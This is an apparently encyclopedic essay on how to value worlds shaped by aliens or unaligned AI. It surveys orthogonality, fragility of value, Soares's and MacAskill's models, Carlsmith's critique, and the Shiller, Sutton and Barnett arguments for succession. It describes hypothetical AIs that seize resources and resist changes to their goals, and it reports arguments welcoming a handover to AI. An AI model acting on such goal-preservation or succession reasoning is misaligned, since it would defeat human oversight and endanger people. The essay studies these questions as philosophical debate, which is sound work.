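# Judging worlds made by agents whose values differ from ours

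## What is being judged, and against what

Judging worlds that non-human agents have made is a problem in value theory, the study of what makes one state of affairs better than another. The agents might be aliens, artificial minds, or descendants of ours so changed that we would find their aims strange. The problem also involves population ethics, which compares worlds with different numbers of inhabitants, and metaethics, which concerns what moral claims are and whether any are true. Much of the recent writing comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence, but most of the arguments apply equally to an alien civilisation.

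Suppose such a civilisation exists and is "loud". *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines loud aliens as those that visibly change the volumes of space they control and keep expanding fast until they meet each other. This civilisation has taken apart the planets of some ten thousand star systems and built an enormous lattice out of them. The lattice houses nobody and computes nothing. Its builders want it to exist and to grow, but no human would have chosen it. Is it good that they built it?

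The question has no single answer, because "good" could mean several things here and nobody has yet said what the lattice is being compared with.

### Three questions inside one

One question is whether the world is good for its makers, that is, whether their lives go well and they get what they want. This matters only if the makers are moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Most people think a dog is a moral patient and a thermostat is not. The lattice builders may or may not be moral patients, since a system can steer matter effectively towards some outcome without, as far as anyone can show, feeling anything when it succeeds.

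Or one could be asking whether the world is good by our own values. Most writers take this to mean our reflected values, which are what a person or group would value after learning more and thinking longer under good conditions, rather than the opinions people hold today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early version of this idea, suggesting that we ask a very capable machine how we would have evaluated an outcome if we had deliberated carefully for a very long time, with more memory and better intelligence. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, base their whole analysis on the same idea and acknowledge that the process will differ from person to person. Some people would want to revise their values after millions of years of philosophical discussion, while others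 would keep their present intuitions and only correct their facts, for instance about consciousness. So "our reflected values" may not be a single set of values, and two people could reflect carefully and honestly and still disagree about the lattice.

A judge can also ask whether the world is good regardless of what anyone values. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, the builders and the humans could both be mistaken about the lattice's worth. If they are wrong, there is no such fact to be mistaken about, and a human judge can appeal only to reflected values.

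People run these questions together partly because the answers affect one another. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. For someone whose reflected values are total utilitarian, ten billion contented builders add as much to that sum as ten billion equally contented humans. Someone who values friendship or variety for their own sake might agree that the builders are content and still think their world lacks much of what matters. Total utilitarians also disagree about what well-being is. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count pleasure and pain but also allow complex values and the satisfaction of preferences. An unfeeling builder that gets its lattice has no well-being if only pleasure and pain count, but perhaps a great deal if satisfied preferences count too.

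### Clever agents with strange goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent could be intelligent enough to dismantle planets without having worked out what is worth building. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows some small exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may soon lose its intelligence.

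A moral realist might reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral facts and then act on them. Bostrom answers that the orthogonality thesis can hold even if such facts exist and fully grasping them is enough to move anyone to act, since an agent might be superb at getting what it wants but lack some other faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner.

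This answer works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly enough to exclude moral insight. His thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely to exist. A moral realist who thinks physics and ethics draw on the same general ability can therefore accept the thesis as he states it and still expect intelligence and moral insight to occur together in practice.

The standard example of a strange goal is the paperclip maximiser. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists attempts to change its goal. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the reference pages of the online community LessWrong, the example uses paperclips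 to show how contingent human values are, because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

Writers fill in the rest of the story differently, though, and the differences matter a great deal. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) describes a version with no consciousness, no art, no philosophy, and no science except what helps to make more paperclips. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, asks readers to picture a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who take satisfaction in each new clip. A human's desire for a luxury wristwatch, taken alone, does not seem to him significantly more worthy than their goal.

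Alexander's galaxy contains nobody for whom things could go well, so the question about the makers doesn't arise. In Barnett's, the makers are doing well, and the remaining dispute is over how much their satisfaction should matter to us. We therefore need to specify whether anyone in a paperclip world is conscious before asking whether that world would be worthless.

### What "unaligned" means

Both sorts of paperclip maker are unaligned, a word that is easy to misread as a moral verdict. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, so the term describes only the AI's motive. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned but mistaken if the employer prefers oranges. Christiano also separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right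 thing from the problem of figuring out which thing is right, and his definition covers only the first.

An unaligned agent is one that does not try to do what humans want, and its own aims may be good or bad. The lattice builders are unaligned only because they have never heard of us, while a machine that faithfully serves a cruel operator is aligned with him. The word "unaligned" probably sounds bad because of the example people usually give. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano illustrated misalignment with a system that wants lots of paperclips in the long run where humanity wants human flourishing, and he called this a "stereotypical bad case". The case is bad because of the paperclips and what happens to the humans, rather than because the system is unaligned. An agent that ignored our wishes might be after something we would admire if we understood it. Christiano himself treats whether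 an AI is aligned and whether it is valuable as separate questions.

### Four worlds to compare

The opening question also lacked a baseline, the alternative against which someone calls a world better or worse. This literature mostly uses four worlds as baselines.

In a human-run world, humans or successors of their choosing hold control, but such a world is not good by definition. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* leaves open whether and how far humanity's continued existence is morally desirable, given our abysmal treatment of animals and the chance that we would treat digital minds as tools too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the share of farmed animals kept on factory farms at 93 per cent, and they think that most of these animals would probably be better off never having lived. They also built a rough model of what would happen if humanity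 as we know it spread into space, taking farmed and wild animals along. Total welfare came out positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals much more weight relative to humans. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, and there are a great many small animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have low confidence in several of the model's other assumptions and say that changing them could flip the sign again, so the model is better evidence of how little we know than of either answer.

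An alien-run world is controlled by agents who are not human and whose aims we did not set. They may have evolved elsewhere or be machines that took over from us. Such worlds include both Alexander's paperclip galaxy and the cheerful story he tells alongside it, in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, squabble over politics, and make art that would mean no more to us than *Ulysses* would to a caveman. Human-run and alien-run worlds are both optimised worlds, meaning that capable agents have largely arranged them to satisfy the agents' own preferences.

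Untouched nature has living things in it and nobody in charge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that insects and spiders outnumber humans by between a hundred million and ten billion to one, and that most small wild animals belong to species in which nearly all the young live very briefly and die painfully. They think wild nature, which many people picture as pleasant, would probably score below zero on most welfarist views, where only the welfare of sentient beings matters, although they say we know too little about animal lives to be confident. Someone who values a working ecosystem for itself would score it quite differently.

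The empty world contains only rock, gas and starlight. A welfarist assigns it a value of exactly zero, so it can rank above a living world. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, argues that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how we go extinct, and that the end of all life on Earth could be positive on some views. Both the empty world and untouched nature are unoptimised, meaning that nobody has arranged them.

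The verdict on the lattice depends on what it is compared with. It is better than ten thousand empty star systems, provided that the builders are moral patients and nothing in their territory suffers. Whether it is better than the same systems full of wildlife depends on what those animals' lives were like. It may be much worse than whatever humans would eventually have done there.

The choice of baseline can reverse a practical conclusion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask what happens to the case for preventing human extinction once we stop assuming that space would stay empty without us. Aliens, a later species on Earth or an AI we made might settle it instead. They describe Ana, who thinks human settlement of space would be bad on balance, and Chris, who thinks it would be good. The figures below, invented to show the arithmetic, put the empty world at 0 and the chance that someone else settles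 space without us at one half. The value of keeping humans around is therefore the human-run figure minus half the alien-run figure.

| | Human-run | Alien-run | Value of keeping humans if space would stay empty | Value if others may take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | −2 | −6 | −2 | +1 |
| Chris, if aliens do fairly well | +10 | +4 | +10 | +8 |
| Chris, if aliens do badly | +10 | −4 | +10 | +12 |

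Ana still dislikes the human future just as much as before, but she now has a reason to protect it. Chris's reason gets weaker or stronger depending on the aliens. All this depends on Ana rating an alien-run future lower than a human-run one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend that ranking by assuming that our reflected values depend on some aspects of being human, such as human culture or the structure of the brain, and so would overlap more with our descendants' values than with those of aliens. That is plausible enough for someone who values many specifically human things, but less obviously true for someone who cares only about well-being.

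How the makers acquired their world is also a separate question from whether that world is good. Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources, and he bets that nearly everyone would want to stop it. He explains that the basic rights to life, liberty and property override the question of who is more advanced. A person can agree with him and still believe that the aliens' civilisation would be a good place.

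### What hangs on the answer

People are building artificial minds now and have to decide how much money, effort and delay to spend on keeping the future in human hands. Part of the answer depends on the gap between the human-run world and the one that would replace it. Say that the human-run future is worth 100 units. If the replacement would be worth nothing, then lowering the chance of losing control by one percentage point is worth 1 unit. If the replacement would be worth 90, the same reduction is worth a tenth of a unit. (This leaves out the people alive at the time of the handover, who might all die in it.)

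Barnett argues that for a total utilitarian the gap could be close to zero. He finds arguments on both sides of whether unaligned AIs would be less likely than aligned ones to be conscious or to create consciousness, and he tentatively concludes that the value of alignment work to a total utilitarian is very uncertain and plausibly about neutral. The work looks much more clearly beneficial to someone who wants to preserve the human species, or who cares about the people now living. Barnett thinks pausing AI development is worth far less to someone who cares about the people now living than to someone who wants to preserve the species.

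The quarrel extends beyond philosophers. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, according to a press report that Alexander quotes, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, and Musk answered that he was pro-human. Alexander at first thought this was an unbridgeable difference in values. He then noticed that he could agree with either man, depending on what he imagined the digital life forms would be like, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about facts.

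Writers have defended five main positions. The first is that human values are fragile. Getting a single part of them wrong can lose most of their worth, so a world optimised for almost anything else would be nearly worthless. The second is that the satisfaction of other conscious agents counts as much as ours, which is why Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, calls the attempt to privilege human values over those of AIs "largely arbitrary and baseless". The third is that some successors would be acceptable heirs and others would not, depending on what they are like. The fourth is that humans may side with humanity without first proving that a human future would be better from an impartial standpoint. The fifth is that if careful thinkers can get better at ethics, as Bostrom supposed in 2003, then minds that think better than ours might also judge value better.

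## The view that most other values would leave a nearly worthless world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this view in a 2009 essay on the fragility of value. He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals in detail, along with the "metamorals" we use to revise them. He said a full defence would take about three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias and didn't try to repeat it, but the main argument is short.

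### How losing one part could lose the rest

Humans want many things, including pleasure, variety, knowledge, freedom and some contact with the real world, and a mind could want most of these without wanting the rest. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines minds that value everything humans value except one thing.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that each lack one human value. A mind without boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over, would work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time, across all the space it could reach. A mind without the idea that feelings should be about something would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. If the missing part were the value of conscious experience, the discoveries would be real but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this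 last case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

An agent that lacks part of our values does the most damage when it is powerful. Suppose 100 units of resources are split between pleasure and variety, and the result's value to us is the product of the two amounts. An even split is worth 50 × 50, or 2,500. If an agent that cares only about pleasure can move just ten units from variety to pleasure, the result is worth 60 × 40, or 2,400, a loss we would hardly notice. If it can move everything, the result is worth 100 × 0, or zero.

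These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the multiplication. If worth were instead the sum of the two square roots, the all-pleasure world would keep about 71 per cent of the best total. So Yudkowsky's argument requires not just a missing part, but also an agent strong enough to push things to the extreme and parts of value that can't make up for one another. He claims only that there is more than one part whose loss would ruin everything, not that this is true of every part.

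Yudkowsky thinks that even a very clever mind would not see itself as wasting the universe, because it would check its behaviour against its own goals and find nothing wrong. The same reasoning underlies the orthogonality thesis. He also doesn't expect every mind to feel boredom just because boredom is useful. Someone who will eat out in the same town for a thousand nights should try many restaurants early on and then mostly return to the best one. An agent that explores only as a means to something else will do the same. Humans want novelty for its own sake because natural selection turned a useful habit into a feeling that persists even when it is no longer useful.

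That answer works best for an agent with no rivals. Several civilisations with different aims would have to keep watching one another and adapting, so none could safely settle into one perfect moment. The result might still be bad by our standards, but it would be less likely to be the same everywhere.

Robin Hanson, the first author of the paper on loud aliens, disagreed with the essay. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values rather than some others. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's winding path looks lucky to us because we judge it with the values it gave us. This removes the coincidence, but the lattice builders could say the same about their lattice. Yudkowsky would accept that, because he means "worthless" by human values, and he doesn't think humans have any others to judge with.

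### Why its holders call the view cosmopolitan

Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us, trade goods we can't imagine and live lives whose stories we could never understand, so he doesn't seem to be simply taking the side of humans. He thinks the future will look like this if things go right, but objects to the assumption that it will do so whoever is in charge. Only some humans want the universe to hold many kinds of mind, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't want it at all. If the agents who control the future don't want it, he sees no reason for a strange and wonderful civilisation to appear.

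Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, defended the word "cosmopolitan" at length in a 2022 essay arguing that a great future needs superintelligent AI and much else. He treats cosmopolitanism as a particular value, not an average of what every agent wants. He imagines a species of ant-people who would gladly murder us and lay eggs in our corpses, and who trade with us only because we are well defended. Soares thinks we should be fond of them anyway. But if the ant-people are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a weaker species on a planet in their territory, a good cosmopolitan cares about the Fuzzies too and bargains for their safety. Averaging our values with those of the ant-people, who are indifferent to the Fuzzies, would mean giving up some of that care.

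Soares therefore thinks that meeting aliens would probably make the future better, even though humans would end up with less of the universe. He also thinks we should care whether a given galaxy goes to them or to us. He expects most of the value in a shared universe to come from humans and from their dealings with the aliens. A critic might find this a suspiciously comfortable conclusion for a human. Soares answers that any standard that moves us to act must already be in us somewhere, including the standard by which we call our present values flawed. A moral realist will ask whether that standard is also correct, but Soares doesn't think there is any further fact for it to match.

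### Soares's scale

Soares's essay gives a finer assessment than "nearly worthless." Rob Bensinger, who expanded the essay from a shorter draft and from conversations with Soares, asked him to sort possible futures into seven grades and estimate how likely each grade was under different rulers. Soares calls the resulting numbers rough and off the cuff.

The table gives his grades with two of his estimates, converted from odds into percentages. Both estimates are for a scenario he considers unrealistic, in which humans never build superintelligent AI. In the first, nobody else interferes with them, while in the second, aliens may turn up.

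| Grade | What it means | Humans left alone | Aliens may turn up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with the lives of fairly happy people of 2022 | 3% | 21% |
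| Conscious meh | Worse than that, but no worse than empty space, with plenty of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious meh | The same range, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 | about 0 |

Soares gives ordinary humans more than an 80 per cent chance of some sort of utopia if nobody overpowers them. The second column looks so different because he expects them to be overpowered. He gives them a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of their part of the universe, evolved aliens a 50 per cent chance of taking it, and a misaligned AI built by aliens a 30 per cent chance.

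Those figures also suggest that he gives a random alien species, left to arrange everything, roughly two chances in five of producing a "pretty good" world. In the second column, the chance of a "pretty good" future rises to 21 per cent. Humans account for a fifth of the probability in that column but contribute less than one percentage point of the 21. Since he thinks misaligned AI almost never does so well, nearly all of the remaining 20 or so points must come from the evolved aliens, who account for half the probability.

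Soares's best guess is that a random alien civilisation would be much better than empty space, so he does not think that non-human values in general lead to worthlessness. He does think such a civilisation would be orders of magnitude less valuable than one of even unassisted humans. He guesses that most aliens are more like very strange "brethren" than like paperclip maximisers. He suspects the most common kind is a species that does fascinating things but feels nothing, and he thinks humans might, on reflection, prize such a species.

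He expects much worse from a misaligned AI. He thinks it would by default turn everything into "molecular squiggles", tiny structures of no interest that happen to score well on whatever goal the AI ended up with. He rates this outcome "unconscious meh", about as valuable as the empty world.

### Why he ranks evolved aliens above misaligned AI

Soares ranks the aliens higher because a process like the one that made us also made them, not because of what their minds are made of. He sees nothing inherently worse about silicon, and he wants people to build digital minds eventually.

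Natural selection favours traits that help creatures leave descendants, and the creatures it shapes end up wanting various things that once helped with that, such as food, status and the welfare of their young. Soares calls these the "shatterings" of the original target. An alien species would have its own shatterings, but some might resemble ours because they come from the same target. Aliens would also probably have brains specified by a small genome, as we do, and have had to live in societies. AI developers instead select for good performance on tasks that they hope require intelligence, and Soares expects the shatterings of that target to overlap much less with anything we care about.

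Whether such agents would be conscious also matters. Soares suspects that human consciousness depends on an accident of evolution, a kind of mental short cut that a process aimed purely at intelligence would be unlikely to find. Assuming his picture of consciousness contains no huge mistake, he gives odds of one to two, or one to three, that many advanced alien species are sentient rather than few. He puts the chance of such a mistake at about a quarter. He is more pessimistic about AI, and is about 90 per cent confident that if someone made hundreds of unrelated misaligned superintelligences, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious.

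Aliens more like us could also be worse. An agent that cares about conscious experience can produce suffering as well as joy, whereas squiggles hurt nobody. Humans show that evolution can make creatures that are both sentient and sadistic. Soares therefore expects conscious species to create both the best and the worst alien-run worlds, and he guesses that the good cases outweigh the bad.

This is weak support for such a large difference. Soares acknowledges that humans are the only example we have, and that his guess about aliens being better than paperclip maximisers could easily be wrong. He also doesn't describe the model of consciousness his estimates rely on. His argument about AI depends on how training affects a system's values, which researchers can study, and developers now train their systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

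### Value as a product of factors

Soares gives humans good odds of at least a weak utopia. The philosopher William MacAskill is much less confident that even a free and prosperous human future would achieve most of what was possible. He argues this in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the *Better Futures* series (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

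The essay assigns 0 to human extinction with no worthwhile successor and 1 to a "best feasible future", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is a "eutopia". These values are defined by comparing gambles, so a future is worth less than 0.5 if an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

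The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would surely prefer this world to a coin toss between extinction and something better. MacAskill nevertheless thinks that it could fall far short of the best possible future because of flaws its inhabitants would never notice. If only conscious experience matters, people who spend their lives striving and making friends are wasting resources that could have supported far more bliss. If achievement and friendship matter for their own sake, a future of blissful machines with no autonomy could lack almost everything of value.

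Forethought models this by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. They might be things like happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five factors at 50 per cent each, the future is worth

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125

or about 3 per cent of the maximum, although the average score is still one half. The expected value is the same if each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and in that case three-quarters of futures come out below 0.034. A single bad score can do nearly all the damage. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average of 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

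This calculation puts Yudkowsky's example of missing boredom into numbers, and it has the same weak point. Multiplying the factors already assumes that a shortage of one spoils the others. If we averaged them, the world with five scores of 50 per cent would be worth 50 per cent. The calculation also treats the scores as independent, but a civilisation wise enough to get one thing right may be more likely to get the others right. In the extreme case where all five random scores are always equal, the expected value rises from about 3 per cent to about 17 per cent. Forethought presents the calculation as a toy model, which seems fair. It shows how value would be fragile if it had this structure, but we need other reasons to think that it does.

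The model applies to futures run by humans as well as those run by aliens or machines. If most human-run futures are worth about 3 per cent, an alien-run future worth nothing would be only about 3 percentage points worse. Someone can therefore believe that value is very fragile and still think that little depends on who is in charge, unless humans are especially likely to pursue the right goal and achieve it.

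### Which moral views are fussy

The essay calls a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great according to it, and "easygoing" if a wide range would be. It classifies views by how likely a mostly great future would be if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. On a fussy view the chance is very small, say under 1 per cent.

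Under total utilitarianism, only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. The view treats value as linear in resources, so twice as much matter put to the same good use is worth twice as much. Forethought estimates that we could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation that kept to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Some ways of using matter also probably produce far more well-being than others, so a civilisation that used every galaxy in a merely decent way would still lose most of the achievable value.

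A world can be nearly worthless on this scale and still be wonderful. In one illustration, the essay gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on an unbounded view, even though its hundred billion people are happy and it is far better than an empty world. The score is low only because the universe could have held so much more value. Yudkowsky's paperclips are worthless in a stronger sense, since he sees nothing there whose loss anyone would mourn.

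One natural reply is that value doesn't keep growing like this. Perhaps a world that already has trillions of happy people gains little from another trillion, and perhaps there is a ceiling that value can approach but never pass. This would make the future much less fragile. Suppose one star system full of good lives brings a world halfway to the ceiling. If the lattice builders control 10²² stars, Forethought's figure for the stars within reach, and set aside one in a million for free and happy people, those people would have 10¹⁶ star systems. The world would be almost as good as it could be, even if the rest of the lattice were worth nothing.

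MacAskill's essay considers this reply and finds that most versions of it don't help. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes almost no difference, because the universe is probably vast and probably contains many other civilisations already. Our corner would be a tiny addition to an enormous total, and over tiny additions even a flattening curve is close to a straight line. (The next pound means less to a billionaire than to a pauper, but her next two pounds mean almost exactly the same to her as each other.)

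The ceiling therefore has to apply to the difference our own civilisation makes, and then it matters how we combine good things with bad. If we total the good and the bad separately, and each total flattens out at the same rate, then one star system's worth of misery subtracts as much value as one star system's worth of happiness adds, which is half the maximum. A civilisation with 10²² stars could be almost perfect and still fail to be mostly great because one part in 10²² was bad.

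We could instead subtract the bad from the good first and apply the ceiling to what is left. This view really is easygoing, and the lattice builders, with their million-to-one reserve, do well on it even if some of their subjects are miserable. Forethought finds it hard to believe because of what it implies when a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would then raise the world from no better than extinction to mostly great. The view may also favour extinction, because if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible one can outweigh a large chance of a good one.

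Those are real drawbacks, but a person might rather accept them than hold that a hundred billion happy lives achieve a ten-thousandth of what matters. The survey also covers only moral views on which every pair of futures can be ranked and the differences given numbers, which Forethought acknowledges is a substantial assumption. Someone who thinks a human utopia and a strange alien one are not comparable is neither fussy nor easygoing in this sense.

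We also don't have to be certain of one view. The essay splits belief equally among three views, an unbounded one that gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 and two bounded ones that give it 0.8, for an average of about 0.53. But this average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on all three views. Forethought calls that choice arbitrary and thinks the gap should count for more on the unbounded view, which would lower the average and bring it closer to fussiness.

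### Whether the argument rules out other humans too

Yudkowsky gives the fragility of value as a reason for humans to keep control of the future. In "An even deeper atheism" (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks why it isn't also a reason for each person to keep that control from nearly everyone else.

He first looks for a general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples, and the closest he finds is called "extremal Goodhart". Two sets of values can rank ordinary cases the same way but differ about extreme ones. A powerful optimiser with the first set searches an immense range of possibilities for the one that scores highest, which will probably be extreme. By the second set of values, that possibility may be no better than matter arranged at random.

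This argument sets no minimum difference between the two sets of values, and both could belong to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to repeat the best experience for ever, or to live in an experience machine. If they would still think so after long reflection, Yudkowsky's view treats them as paperclip maximisers. Classical utilitarians agree about most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might diverge just as much. An egoist wants things for himself, which is of little use to anyone else.

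Defenders of Yudkowsky's position can say that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. One person discussing Soares's essay predicted that extrapolating from their own brain alone would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating from everybody's, partly because they would want to take everyone else into account. Carlsmith calls this sort of convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. It is especially hard for Yudkowsky and Soares to defend, because they expect an AI's values to change in an arbitrary direction as it reflects, with no moral facts to correct them. Soares describes the first AI minds as a messy pile of parts whose final goals depend on how they settle their internal conflicts, and Carlsmith observes that this describes human minds quite well.

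One could also argue that selfish wants have a limit. Once Bob has everything he could want for himself, most of the universe is left over for his more generous aims. This applies the bounded-value reply to a person instead of a moral theory. But if this makes Bob safe, Carlsmith asks, couldn't someone build an AI whose wants are limited too?

Taken far enough, the argument implies the absurd conclusion that I can't trust other people with the future, because their values differ slightly from mine, or even myself tomorrow, because I might read a book or fall in love and change a little. I could trust only the person I am right now. Carlsmith doesn't believe this or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips. But he objects that the premises lead toward this conclusion unless someone adds a reason to stop short of it.

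The argument is probably most open to objection over how much the other agent's values differ from ours. Carlsmith reports the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different from us. Removing boredom altogether is a much bigger change than adding a little patience with repetition, and the ruin of a world after the first change tells us little about what would follow the second. The argument also gives one agent control of everything. Population growth keeps adding people whose values differ from ours, and few of us think that each new person makes the world worse, presumably because none of them has that much control.

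Without such a limit, a human-run future loses most of its advantage, because most of the humans who might run it would also produce a world that the rest of us found nearly worthless. If there is a limit, we have to find out how far an agent's values are from ours and in which respects, not just whether they are human. Carlsmith suggests that looking at differences between people could help, because wherever those differences turn out not to be ruinous, we learn something about how different values must be to ruin a world.

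## The view that other agents' satisfaction counts as much as ours

The problem Carlsmith describes about other humans arises because, on the fragility view, we judge every agent by how closely its values match our own. A total utilitarian asks only how well lives go, so an agent's bizarre aims don't in themselves count against it.

Larry Page may believe something like this, but the detailed account comes from Elon Musk, who was arguing with him. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* reports Musk's testimony that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist". Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and told the story to explain why he had helped to start it, so he had some reason to make Page sound reckless. Axios' *Musk casts himself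 as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes the AI in question as "potentially sentient". The charge of speciesism depends on that qualification, because preferring people to a machine that isn't sentient doesn't wrong the machine.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), has publicly defended succession. In a 2023 talk he urged people to plan for a handover to AI instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview he argued that it will happen because nobody governs the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents tend to gain power over time. Even if these claims are true, they show only that succession is coming, not that it would be good. Sutton welcomes it because he sees the universe as developing from dust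 to stars, planets, life and then designed minds, which we could regard as our offspring and be proud of, though parents' pride in a child usually depends partly on what the child does.

### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that succession would be good. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, able to fall in love, feel joy and write novels full of self-doubt. He also assumes that leaving out our vices will be fairly easy. Natural selection gave us traits that kept our ancestors alive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result we age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly, and Shiller sees no need to pass any of this on.

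Shiller's moral argument starts from the belief, which most people share, that it would be wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves, for instance by warming the climate. Most people think this even though our choice also affects who is born, so the people who suffer would otherwise never have existed. Shiller thinks anyone who believes this should also believe that we ought to make future generations much better off when doing so requires little sacrifice from us. We normally treat harming people as worse than failing to benefit them because a harm leaves a particular person worse off than before. But different choices produce different populations in the far future, so no particular person there is left worse off, and we can compare only the populations' levels of well-being.

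He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the distant future. If those counted heavily and the good effects counted for nothing, we could hardly do anything.

Shiller concludes that once artificial lives can be much better than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and give them the resources. He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. Humanity would dwindle over generations, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He calls this the good and decent thing for us to do as a species, but doesn't say whether we would be obliged to do it. He suggests in a footnote that replacing all animal life on Earth would be about as well justified, because wild animals suffer so much.

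Someone might reply that imperfection gives human lives their depth. Shiller agrees that a life needs obstacles, but he thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery or the best lifespan. Designers could give artificial creatures gambling problems or bad luck in love if that made their lives better. He also doubts that improving humans would be as easy as starting afresh, and even improved humans would need a lot of food and land. Some people may value humans for adding to the world's diversity, but Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

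Shiller accepts that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. He assumes that the designers have almost complete control over what their successors are like, which they would lack if an unaligned agent took over. His argument therefore supports replacement by carefully chosen minds, but gives little support to the view Musk attributes to Page, that it would be fine for humans to disappear as long as some AI survived.

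### Barnett's starting point

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues the harder case, about agents whose values nobody chose. He begins with the fact that under utilitarianism, it doesn't matter whose preferences are satisfied. Suppose ten billion lattice builders are conscious and get what they want, and that we could have made them want gardens instead. They would have been just as satisfied with gardens, so for a utilitarian, changing what they want does no good in itself.

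The number of moral patients and the quality of their lives could still matter to a utilitarian, which is why Barnett asks whether aligned AIs would be more likely to be conscious or to create conscious beings.

The unaligned AI he has in mind is whatever companies would build if all alignment researchers resigned tomorrow, and he expects companies to go on training their systems to be docile and useful. Employees are unaligned in this sense too, since they don't share all of their employer's preferences and wouldn't work without pay. Readers who picture "molecular squiggles" when they hear "unaligned" will find his argument absurd, partly because they are thinking of a different kind of agent.

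### Whether capable minds would be conscious

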